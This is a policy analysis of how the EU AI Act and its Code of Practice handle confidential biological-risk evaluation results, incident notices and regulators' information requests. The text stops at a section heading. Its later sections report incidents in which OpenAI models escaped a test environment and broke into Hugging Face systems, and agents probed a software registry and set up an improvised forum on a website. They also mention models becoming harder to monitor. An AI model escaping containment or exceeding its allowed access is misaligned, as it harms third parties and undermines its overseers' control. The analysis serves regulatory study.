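# Confidentiality duties of the EU AI Office, scientific panel and national authorities

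## Who receives information under the AI Act, and what a pathogen-relevant finding contains

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the products that people and companies use. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers build into many products. A provider is a company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based. Providers must document how they trained and tested their models and show regulators the documentation on request. Open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*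 (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among these risks, along with loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

A provider that tests its model for biological risk will have results showing how much the model helps with work on dangerous biological agents. Regulators can ask for those results, and Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to keep them confidential. Whether that duty is enough depends largely on how many people read the results and how much detail the results contain.

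### Who may receive what

The table follows the amended Act as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Recipient | Who they are | What may reach them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models | Technical documentation on request (Articles 53 and 91); serious-incident reports (Article 55); access to the model, including source code (Article 92) |
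| National authorities | Bodies that each member state designates | Technical documentation on request (Article 53); incident reports "as appropriate" (Article 55); model information from the AI Office for an investigation into a high-risk system (Article 75) |
| AI Board | One representative per member state | News of the scientific panel's alerts and of the Commission's measures (Article 90); consultation before an evaluation (Article 92) |
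| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Information that the Commission requests from a provider after the panel has asked for it (Article 91) |
| Article 92 experts | Independent experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model | Whatever access the evaluation involves (Article 92) |

The AI Office is part of the Commission. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission, so the Commission holds any document that a provider sends to the Office. The Commission also has exclusive power to supervise and enforce Chapter V.

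Despite that exclusive power, Article 53 names the national authorities alongside the AI Office as recipients of the technical documentation. The national authorities include market surveillance authorities, which check products, and notifying authorities, which designate and monitor the bodies that certify products. Each member state must have at least one of each, although a single body may do both jobs.

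The Commission must inform the Board before acting on a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel about a particular model, but Articles 90 and 92 don't specify how much of the underlying finding the Board sees at that point. The panel advises the AI Office, and under Article 69 member states may also call on its experts for their own enforcement. The Commission may choose Article 92 experts from the panel or from outside it, but all of them must have the relevant expertise and be independent of any provider.

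Private parties also hold copies of the technical documentation. A provider based outside the EU, such as an American or Chinese company, must appoint an authorised representative in the Union, who keeps a copy available to regulators for ten years after the model reaches the market. The representative therefore has the documentation before any regulator asks for it. Companies that build products on a model receive different documents, meant to give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations.

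### The dates

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Under Article 113, the duties for general-purpose models in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 78 and the governance chapter, which provides for the Board and the panel, have applied since the same date.

Article 78 applies from 2 August 2025, though some online copies give a later date. The header of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* gives 2 August 2026 as the date it comes into force "according to Article 113". But the same site's *Article 113* lists Article 78 among the provisions that apply from 2 August 2025, and the law firm Loyens & Loeff gives the same date in *The second wave of AI Act provisions enters into force*. The dates are easy to confuse because Article 78 applies a year earlier than the rest of Chapter IX, on market surveillance, which follows the Act's general start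 date in August 2026.

There was good reason for Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, to apply early. The Commission's powers over model providers are also in Chapter IX, and they started twelve months after the providers' duties, so the Commission could not enforce those duties in the first year. Even so, according to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code by which they can show that they meet their duties, and the AI Office has received information and held technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025. If Article 78 had started in 2026, the AI Office would have received a year's worth of that material before the confidentiality rule applied.

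Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and request measures up to withdrawing a model from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, put the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million and noted that refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine. Under Article 111, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the files on these models may still be incomplete.

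The third date relates to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which amends the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm COBALT noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Its best-known effect is to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare noted in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* before the Regulation was adopted. Article 78 is also unchanged, since the amendments in the text from the Council of the EU (2026) skip from Article 77 to Article 95.

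The Regulation gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so the Office will collect material about products as well as models. It also widened Article 77, which lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents from market surveillance authorities. The article used to cover only certain high-risk systems. That limit is gone, but a body must still need the documents for its mandate.

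Some of these recipients were not ready on time. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), ten months after the governance chapter began to apply. In recital 2 of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators acknowledged delays in setting up national governance. In August the Commission was still reminding member states that enforcement depends on properly designated and adequately resourced authorities.

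### Trade secrets and hazardous information

A trade secret is know-how or business information that is valuable to a company because its competitors do not have it. A typical example is the exact mix of data on which a provider trained a model. If an official leaked it, the provider would lose part of its lead to a rival. The loss could be very large, but it would fall on an identifiable owner, who could sue and try to put a figure on the damage. The owner was also free to publish the secret at any time.

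Disclosing hazardous information can harm people who have nothing to do with the provider. If an official leaked a document that explained how to do something dangerous, the provider might lose no sales. The people at risk would not know the document existed, nobody could have consented to the disclosure on their behalf, and damages paid afterwards would do little for them. Unlike a trade secret, which loses its value as competitors catch up, a dangerous method stays dangerous until someone develops a defence against it.

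Some material is both a trade secret and hazardous, but much of it is only one of the two. A provider may want to keep a bad test score quiet because rivals could use it to win customers, even though the score would be almost useless to an attacker. A transcript in which a model answers a dangerous question may have no commercial value. A provider's confidentiality claims are therefore a reasonable guide to its trade secrets but a poor guide to hazards. Its consent is enough to allow publication of a trade secret, but doesn't determine whether hazardous information should be published.

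Article 78 protects both trade secrets and "public and national security interests", which its first paragraph lists in separate points. Elsewhere in the Act, the drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of business interests. Articles 53 and 55 apply Article 78 to everything that regulators obtain from providers, "including trade secrets", and mention no other kind of sensitive content. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but does not mention public security. Loyens & Loeff's summary of Article 78 for clients also uses intellectual property and trade secrets as its examples. This emphasis does not narrow the legal duty, but it may affect practice, because officials redacting a document will probably look first for the interests that the law mentions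 most often.

### Three levels of detail

The harm that could come from disclosing a pathogen-relevant finding depends mostly on how detailed the finding is, but Articles 53 and 55 do not distinguish between levels of detail. Article 53 requires the documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. Both a one-line result and several thousand transcripts would fit that wording. For confidentiality, it makes sense to separate the verdict, the task description and the test record.

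The verdict is an overall score, or a statement that the model did or did not cross a threshold. A regulator can do a lot with it, such as decide whether to look more closely. It is of little use to an attacker, who could at most learn which of several models to try and would still have to work out what to ask and how to get an answer. The exception is when a provider reports a much higher score with safeguards off than with them on, because an attacker can then infer that only the safeguards prevent the model from giving real help.

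The task description sets out which kinds of task the model is useful for and which it is not. It might record, for example, that a model explains published research well but is unreliable at spotting errors in a plan. Regulators need this information to judge whether a provider's countermeasures cover the right tasks. It would also save an attacker a good deal of trial and error by showing which parts of a project to give to the model and which need human expertise. A leaked description could remain harmful even after the provider repairs the model, because the provider's next version, or a competitor's model with similar training, could well have the same strengths.

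The test record consists of the prompts, the transcripts of the model's answers, and the protocols by which the testers ran and graded the test. A leaked transcript poses a different kind of risk from a leaked verdict or task description, because it already contains the help that a reader would otherwise have to extract from the model despite its refusals and any monitoring by the provider. The transcript remains just as useful if the provider retrains the model or takes it off the market. Leaked prompts that got round the safeguards are dangerous only until the provider fixes the weakness.

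The test record can be hazardous even when the result is reassuring. To grade a model's answers, testers often need correct answers for comparison, which may come from human specialists. A model could fail every question, and that result could be safe to publish, while the grading material was still too dangerous to circulate. A leak would also damage the test, because if the questions entered the training data of later models, good scores would no longer be strong evidence of what those models can do.

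Real documents mix these levels of detail. A score broken down by question type partly describes the tasks, and quoting one answer in an annex adds part of the test record to a summary that otherwise contains only verdicts. A qualified alert must describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons, which would be hard to do for a biological risk without some account of the tasks. The right to documentation in Article 53 does not vary with the level of detail, and the AI Office and the national authorities may request the same file on the same terms.

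## The documentation and safety reports that providers hand over

Most of what a regulator could learn about a model's biological capabilities is initially held by the provider. The Act alone requires providers to hand over much of this information only when a regulator asks. Providers that signed the Code of Practice have agreed to send a good deal of it without being asked, and in more detail than the Act requires.

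### Documents kept ready for a request

Article 53 requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date, and Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents in two parts. The first part applies to every model that the duty covers and mostly concerns engineering: the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. The second part, where biological results belong, applies only to models with systemic risk and requires a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, its adversarial testing.

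Annex XI requires descriptions, so a provider could probably comply by submitting verdicts and task descriptions while keeping the test record on its own systems.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (Article 55(1)(a)), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level (Article 55(1)(b)). Neither duty requires providers to send anything to anyone, unlike the duty on serious incidents. The Commission obtains this material through Article 91, which lets it request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55.

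National authorities have no equivalent of Article 91 for general-purpose models. Article 53 gives them a right to request the technical documentation but does not mention the records that Article 55 requires. If the right excludes those records, a national authority could request the Annex XI description of a biological test but not the transcripts, unless the provider had put them in the same file. Providers would therefore have some control over who can request the most hazardous material through how they organise their documents.

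### The safety framework

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, providers hand over documents by fixed deadlines rather than on request. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Lawfare, the Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations.

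The safety framework, the earlier of the two main documents, describes how a company assesses and manages systemic risk across all its models. A provider must notify the Commission when it is developing a model with systemic risk. A signatory then has at most four weeks to confirm its framework, and must do so at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. The AI Office must have unredacted access within five business days of that confirmation.

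Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, whatever its model is for. For these four, the framework must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier its existing models have reached, and give the assumptions behind the estimate.

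A forecast that a company's models will pass the next biological tier in the spring could help a thief decide which company's models to target and when, even though it contains nothing an attacker could use in a laboratory. Investors and competitors would want the forecast too.

### What a Model Report contains on biological risk

The Model Report covers one model, or several if the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others. The same list of contents applies to each systemic risk, with no separate chapter on biological risk, so what follows is the list as it would apply to biology.

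The company must estimate the probability and severity of harm, which it may express as a single word such as "moderate" or as a range of figures. The report must then compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning that testers have done what they can to bring out its full abilities. This comparison is the only kind of verdict that could help an attacker, if the gap between the two risks is large.

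The company must also justify in detail why it considers the risk acceptable, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must describe every safety mitigation and its limitations. A regulator could hardly judge a release decision without this information, but it would also show someone trying to misuse the model where its weak points are.

On evaluations, Measure 7.3 asks for a lot:

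- all results relevant to understanding the risk
- how the company ran and scored each evaluation, and which tests and tasks it involved
- how the testers elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with those of humans, where such a comparison applies, and across versions of the model
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation

The company must also include any trajectories (step-by-step records of a model's work on a task) that "materially inform" the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can later ask for a much larger random sample.

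Because of the samples, the report that the company routinely sends includes part of the test record. A report covering ten biological evaluations would contain at least fifty samples of what testers asked and what the model produced. The samples are selected at random, so the company cannot pick the least hazardous ones. The trajectories that are most informative about a biological risk are likely to be among the most hazardous.

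The rule makes sense because a score means little to a reader who cannot see what counted as a correct answer. Samwald and colleagues say the samples are meant to allow independent interpretation of the results. But the minimum of five samples per evaluation is the same for a test of persuasive writing as for a test of work with dangerous agents. The Code's recitals also tie the level of detail in reporting to the level of risk, so the files on the most dangerous models should be the most detailed.

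### When the report is due

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may take up to 15 more business days if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it immediately submits an interim report. The interim report must contain the signatory's reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the evaluation results or the samples. The AI Office may therefore have the signatory's conclusion on biological risk without the supporting evidence for about three weeks after a launch.

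The company must update the report when something seriously undermines its justification, such as a serious incident or a marked change in the model's capabilities. It must finish the update before releasing a deliberate change to the model. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose capabilities and behaviour have not changed. Each update must reach the AI Office within five business days of being confirmed. The Office will therefore hold several versions of the same biological assessment, each with a log explaining what changed and why.

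These deadlines do not apply to a model that the company never places on the market. The AI Office may still learn something about it, because the framework contains forecasts and the Model Report for a released model must outline the company's development plans for the next six months.

### The exception for national security law

Under Measure 7.7, the Model Report must reach the AI Office without redactions, "unless they are required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject". Companies cannot redact material because it is commercially secret or hazardous. A company that considered a biological transcript too dangerous to send would still have to send it, unless a national security law required the redaction. Companies may deliver the report through a public link or a sufficiently secure channel that the Office specifies, but only the secure channel makes sense for a full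 report with biological samples.

The exception applies only when a law requires the redaction, so a government's informal request for secrecy is not enough. The law does not have to be European, however. If the US government has classified a finding and US law forbids an American company from passing it to the Commission, the company may redact it and still comply with the Code.

This is most likely to matter where a government took part in the testing. A government laboratory might, for example, test a model on questions drawn from classified work on biological weapons and tell the company that the model did well. The company may have delayed the release or added safeguards because of the result, but the AI Office would see a blacked-out passage. Measure 7.7 does not oblige the company to replace the passage with a summary or to name the law that required the redaction.

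Other parts of the Code reduce the gap somewhat. Companies must state in the report whether input from external actors, including governments, informed the decision to proceed. The Office might learn that a government's view mattered without learning what the government had found. Companies may also use "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which replace classified questions with unclassified ones, and can report those results in full. A proxy's usefulness to the Office depends on how closely it matches the classified evaluation, which is hard to check from outside.

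A company can sometimes leave out an outside tester's report even when nothing in it is classified. Measure 7.4 requires companies to include available reports from independent evaluators only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If a foreign institute tested a model under a confidentiality agreement, the company could leave out the institute's report, but it would still have to give the AI Office its own evaluation results.

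The exception belongs to the voluntary Code, and Article 91 contains no equivalent. If the Commission formally requested the blacked-out passage, the company might have to choose between a fine in the EU and breaching its own country's secrecy law. It would be more practical for the AI Office to use its power to evaluate the model and try to reach the result independently. If it succeeded, the Commission would have its own version of the finding, which the foreign government had not classified and which the Commission would have to protect under its own rules.

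The framework has no matching exception. Signatories must supply it unredacted, presumably because it describes processes and thresholds and is unlikely to contain classified results.

### What the public gets and what only the regulator gets

Signatories must also publish a summarised version of the Model Report if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Many developers publish a similar document, known as a system card, when they release a model, and the Code allows them to publish more than the minimum it requires. The table compares that minimum with what the AI Office receives, using the three levels of detail from the previous section.

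| Level of detail | Model Report for the AI Office | Minimum in the published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Risk estimate; all relevant scores; comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited | High-level description of the results |
| Task description | Tests and tasks, scoring, elicitation methods, comparison with humans | None specified |
| Test record | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation; revealing trajectories; more samples on request | None specified |

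A company may remove material from the published summary to keep its safeguards effective and to protect sensitive commercial information. There is no separate ground for removing material because it could endanger the public. For example, a list of the biological tasks at which a model excels might reveal nothing about its safeguards and have no commercial value, so neither ground would cover it. In practice, the company can still leave the list out because the summary need only be high-level.

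Nearly all the task descriptions and test records in a Model Report may therefore be held only by the company, its testers and the AI Office. If a company publishes only the minimum, a leak from the Office would release material that the public has never seen in any form.

### Requests under Article 91

The Code binds only its signatories, and even a full Model Report leaves some questions unanswered. Requests under Article 91 can go to any provider of a general-purpose model, and can cover existing documents and further information needed to assess compliance. The scientific panel can prompt such a request. Before sending one, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. According to the European Commission, the Office already treats less formal technical dialogues as its "first tool of choice" for checking compliance.

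A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send under the European Commission's *Article 91*. Article 78 lets authorities request only strictly necessary data.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as the EU representative of model providers. He described the Office's approach up to August as very cooperative. "Simple" seems to refer to the first step of an escalating procedure. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs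 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can send a second request if the first goes unanswered, and that a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

The Commission told reporters that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026). The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

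Not all of them received the same questions. Euractiv linked the figure of more than 30 to questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the outlet that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests about safety and security, and that the Commission had left out some providers it was already in close contact with. Mätzler's account also says that only providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Probably well under 30 companies therefore had to answer safety questions.

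Virkkunen described the safety questions in general terms. The Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. None of the topics she named directly concerns biological results, but the answers could still be sensitive. An account of how a company protects its model from theft would help someone trying to steal it, and the stolen model could then provide the biological help that the original safeguards were meant to block.

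In October the Commission also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). According to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. Voluntary disclosure and formal requests can therefore produce two sets of documents on the same events.

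Little is known about the replies. A Commission spokesperson said on 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the October requests and that the Commission was assessing their answers. This comes from a short item on a Chinese financial site, 金融界's *欧盟委员会称已收到OpenAI和Anthropic答复，正评估两家公司就AI模型侵入其他机构系统事件提供的信息* (2026), which carries a notice that AI generated the text. The item does not describe the contents of the answers or mention replies to the August requests.

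The October cases may also settle how far Article 91 reaches. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cited argue that this exemption puts the companies' testing outside the Commission's powers. But Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. If the lawyers are right, a company that found serious biological capabilities in a model and then decided not to release it could refuse to hand over the results.

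## Serious-incident notices

Under Article 55(1)(c), a provider of a model with systemic risk must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Unlike a Model Report, which covers what a model might do, a notice describes harm that the provider believes its model has already helped to cause. If the harm were biological, the provider would have to explain how the model contributed to it.

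Few governments require serious-incident notices. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union did in July 2025. California has since introduced a requirement that defines incidents narrowly, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027 (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

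### Which authorities receive a notice

Article 55 requires the provider to report to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". It does not specify who decides what is appropriate, or which authorities in the 27 member states might qualify. The provider sends the notice, so in practice it makes the first decision. The Code changes "as appropriate" to "as applicable" but gives no criteria either.

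A provider deciding which national authority to notify would most naturally choose one in the country where the harm occurred. But it could also argue that no national authority needs the notice, since the Commission alone supervises its model. If the AI Office disagreed, it could presumably treat the omission as a breach of Article 55. A national authority that wasn't notified could not do the same, because it has no power to enforce Chapter V.

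The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the separate duty in Article 55. Once Article 73 applies, national authorities may learn of some incidents from companies that build high-risk products on a model, whatever the model's own provider decides to tell them.

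A provider that notifies too few authorities of a biological incident could leave health officials in the affected country without information they need quickly, but each extra copy of the notice gives more people access to an account of how a model helped to cause harm. Separate rules govern what a national authority may do with its copy.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident occurs when an AI system malfunctions or is involved in an incident, and one of these harms follows, directly or indirectly:

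- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. Another difficulty is that the definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to models. This matters little for a chatbot, which is a system that uses a model to generate its answers, because a harmful answer comes from both. It is less clear what counts as the system when a company tests a model internally or a user downloads one and runs it on their own computer. *AI Act incident notification* also points out that the Act describes the systemic risks of models, which include "serious consequences to public health and safety", in broader terms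 than the harms in Article 3(49).

The Code adapts the definition to cover incidents in which the involvement of a signatory's model directly or indirectly led to the harm. It also adds serious cybersecurity breaches, a type of harm that Article 3(49) does not list. These include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numerical values needed to run a copy). But under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. A signatory could therefore argue that it does not have to report a breach that causes none of the harms in Article 3(49).

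The Code has no similar addition for biology. A cyberattack may be reportable even if it injures nobody, but a model's help with a dangerous agent becomes reportable only when someone or something suffers serious harm. The cybersecurity category also does not clearly cover leaks of biological findings. If human hackers stole a provider's test transcripts without the model's involvement, the provider might not have to report the theft, even though the transcripts could help an attacker more than the model with its safeguards on.

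### Contents and deadlines

Signatories must submit an initial report that covers, to the best of their knowledge:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- what material is available on the model's part in it
- what the company has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The deadline for the initial report depends on the type of harm and runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Later reports must add a root cause analysis and any patterns from the company's monitoring that are probably connected to the incident.

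| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if the company only suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood", although the Code allows for exceptional circumstances. While the incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident is resolved when the company has corrected the harm, if possible, and dealt with the related systemic risk. The company must keep its records for at least five years. Providers that have not signed the Code have no fixed deadlines but must report without undue delay.

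The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal wrote in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it would have expected a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

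The initial report on a biological incident could stay fairly general, but the root cause analysis must describe the model's outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any way in which the user got round the safeguards. This is equivalent to an evaluation's test record, but for a real case. Unlike an ordinary transcript, it may also show that the model's advice worked.

The Code calls for more detailed notices for more severe incidents. Signatories may redact a notice only as far as other Union law requires, for example to protect a victim's personal data. Unlike the rule for Model Reports, this rule makes no exception for the national security laws of other countries. If American investigators classified the transcripts of an attack, an American company could not rely on the Code to withhold them from the AI Office.

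The Code also mentions a secure channel for Model Reports but does not require one for notices, so a company may choose a poor channel, as happened in a case outside the EU. Fischer and Presta recounted that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. The Code's staged reports should prevent that kind of delay, but they do not stop a company from sending a notice to a public inbox.

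### Three biological cases

If a provider's tests show that a new model helps much more with dangerous biological work than its predecessor did, the provider does not have to send a notice, because the test harmed nobody. A signatory to the Code would instead report the result in the Model Report when it releases the model. A signatory whose model is already on the market must update the report if the result seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for completing the update, so the AI Office could learn about damaged property sooner than about a large increase in biological capability. If the signatory decides not to release the model, no Model Report is due and the AI Office may never see the result.

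Suppose a provider catches a user seeking help with a dangerous agent and closes the account. If the model refused to help, the regulator will probably never hear about it. If the model gave real help first, the case could be a "near miss" under the Code, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. Even if the police arrested someone who had already begun to follow the model's advice, the case would not meet the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) unless serious harm had occurred. A near miss does not require its own notice, but signatories must include it in a notice if it is probably connected to a serious incident that did happen. The Code also lists near misses as an example of grounds for updating the Model Report, so the AI Office should learn of the case from an updated report if the provider recognises it as a near miss.

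The AI Office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler, so an employee who thought their company had dismissed a near miss too easily could still report it to the Office.

Finally, the provider must send a notice if its model directly or indirectly led to someone's death or serious illness, whether through an attack or an accident. For example, it would have to send one if a laboratory worker became seriously ill after following the model's mistaken safety advice. The duty would also cover an outbreak that someone started with the model's help, if the provider knew or reasonably suspected that its model was involved.

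A provider might be slow to learn that its model was involved in an outbreak. Doctors treating the first patients would have no reason to suspect an AI model, and an attacker would be unlikely to mention one. The Code requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers as well as through their own monitoring. But if the attacker had downloaded the model and run it privately, the provider would have no record of the conversation. The reporting deadlines are also long for an outbreak. A provider has up to 15 days after learning of its model's involvement in a serious illness, or 10 days if someone died. Health authorities would probably have to respond before they saw a notice, although Article 78(4) does not prevent public warnings.

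Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argued that if a law requires reports only after grave harm, governments mostly receive information they would have learned anyway. They wrote mainly about American state laws, but their criticism also applies to Article 3(49). They would instead base reporting on how much the information changes the understanding of risk, and they gave signs of advanced capabilities in biology as an example. Under their approach, the first case above would call for a notice and the second might. Regulators would learn of dangers earlier, but they would also hold more hazardous information. Arnold and Llerena wanted clear confidentiality rules to accompany any such duty, though chiefly to protect companies' intellectual property.

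### OpenAI's notice after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is the best-documented case so far of a provider reporting to the AI Office, though it did not involve biology.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. It also reported the incident to the AI Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, quotes a Commission official as telling reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of incidents before they became public. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have published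 OpenAI's notice to the AI Office, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained more than the public account.

Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Fischer and Presta noted that it arguably caused none of the harms in Article 3(49). They also pointed out that the Commission's guidance, which counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Herbosch sits on the scientific panel, but he and Bastians published the article under their own names.

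The other dispute is again about the exemption for pre-market research and testing, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thought the exemption probably put the incident outside the reporting duty. But MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how the limit on real-world testing applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and attacks real systems.

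The incident also involved two models, only one of which was on the market. The business association DIGITAL SME stressed in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe and that OpenAI therefore had reporting duties for it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI attributed the breach chiefly to the other model, which it had never released.

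The case for a duty to report is fairly strong because a released model and a real victim were involved, at least if cybersecurity breaches count. A biological evaluation of an unreleased model would usually involve neither. If the test went as planned, nothing would leave the laboratory, and the exemption would be much harder to dispute.

OpenAI's handling of other incidents suggests that it reads the duty narrowly. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the company had filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

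Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not, while The Next Web wrote that the Commission had confirmed a report. The Next Web also noted that the Code sets no obvious deadline when a model does something unintended but causes no measurable harm.

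Outsiders could discover these incidents because the agents left traces on other people's computers. Hugging Face itself detected the break-in. A conversation about biology leaves no such trace, since only the user and the provider have a copy. If the provider decides the conversation is not reportable, an outside researcher is unlikely to find out and challenge the decision.

### The Commission's follow-up

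In early September, the Commission urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. Constantin noted that by mid-October it had also sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a report by the journalist Maximilian Henning that the Commission had asked both companies additional questions. According to a Commission spokesperson, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

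The question about the number of incidents suggests the Commission did not think the companies' notices gave it a full count. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other civil society groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results.

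The requests also show that reporting is risky for a company. Under the Code, a notice is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubted whether this principle would hold in practice. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident and then faced formal requests for information, backed by the threat of fines. A provider with a borderline biological case might decide it is safer to record the case internally and not classify it as an incident or a near miss.

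## What Article 78 requires, paragraph by paragraph

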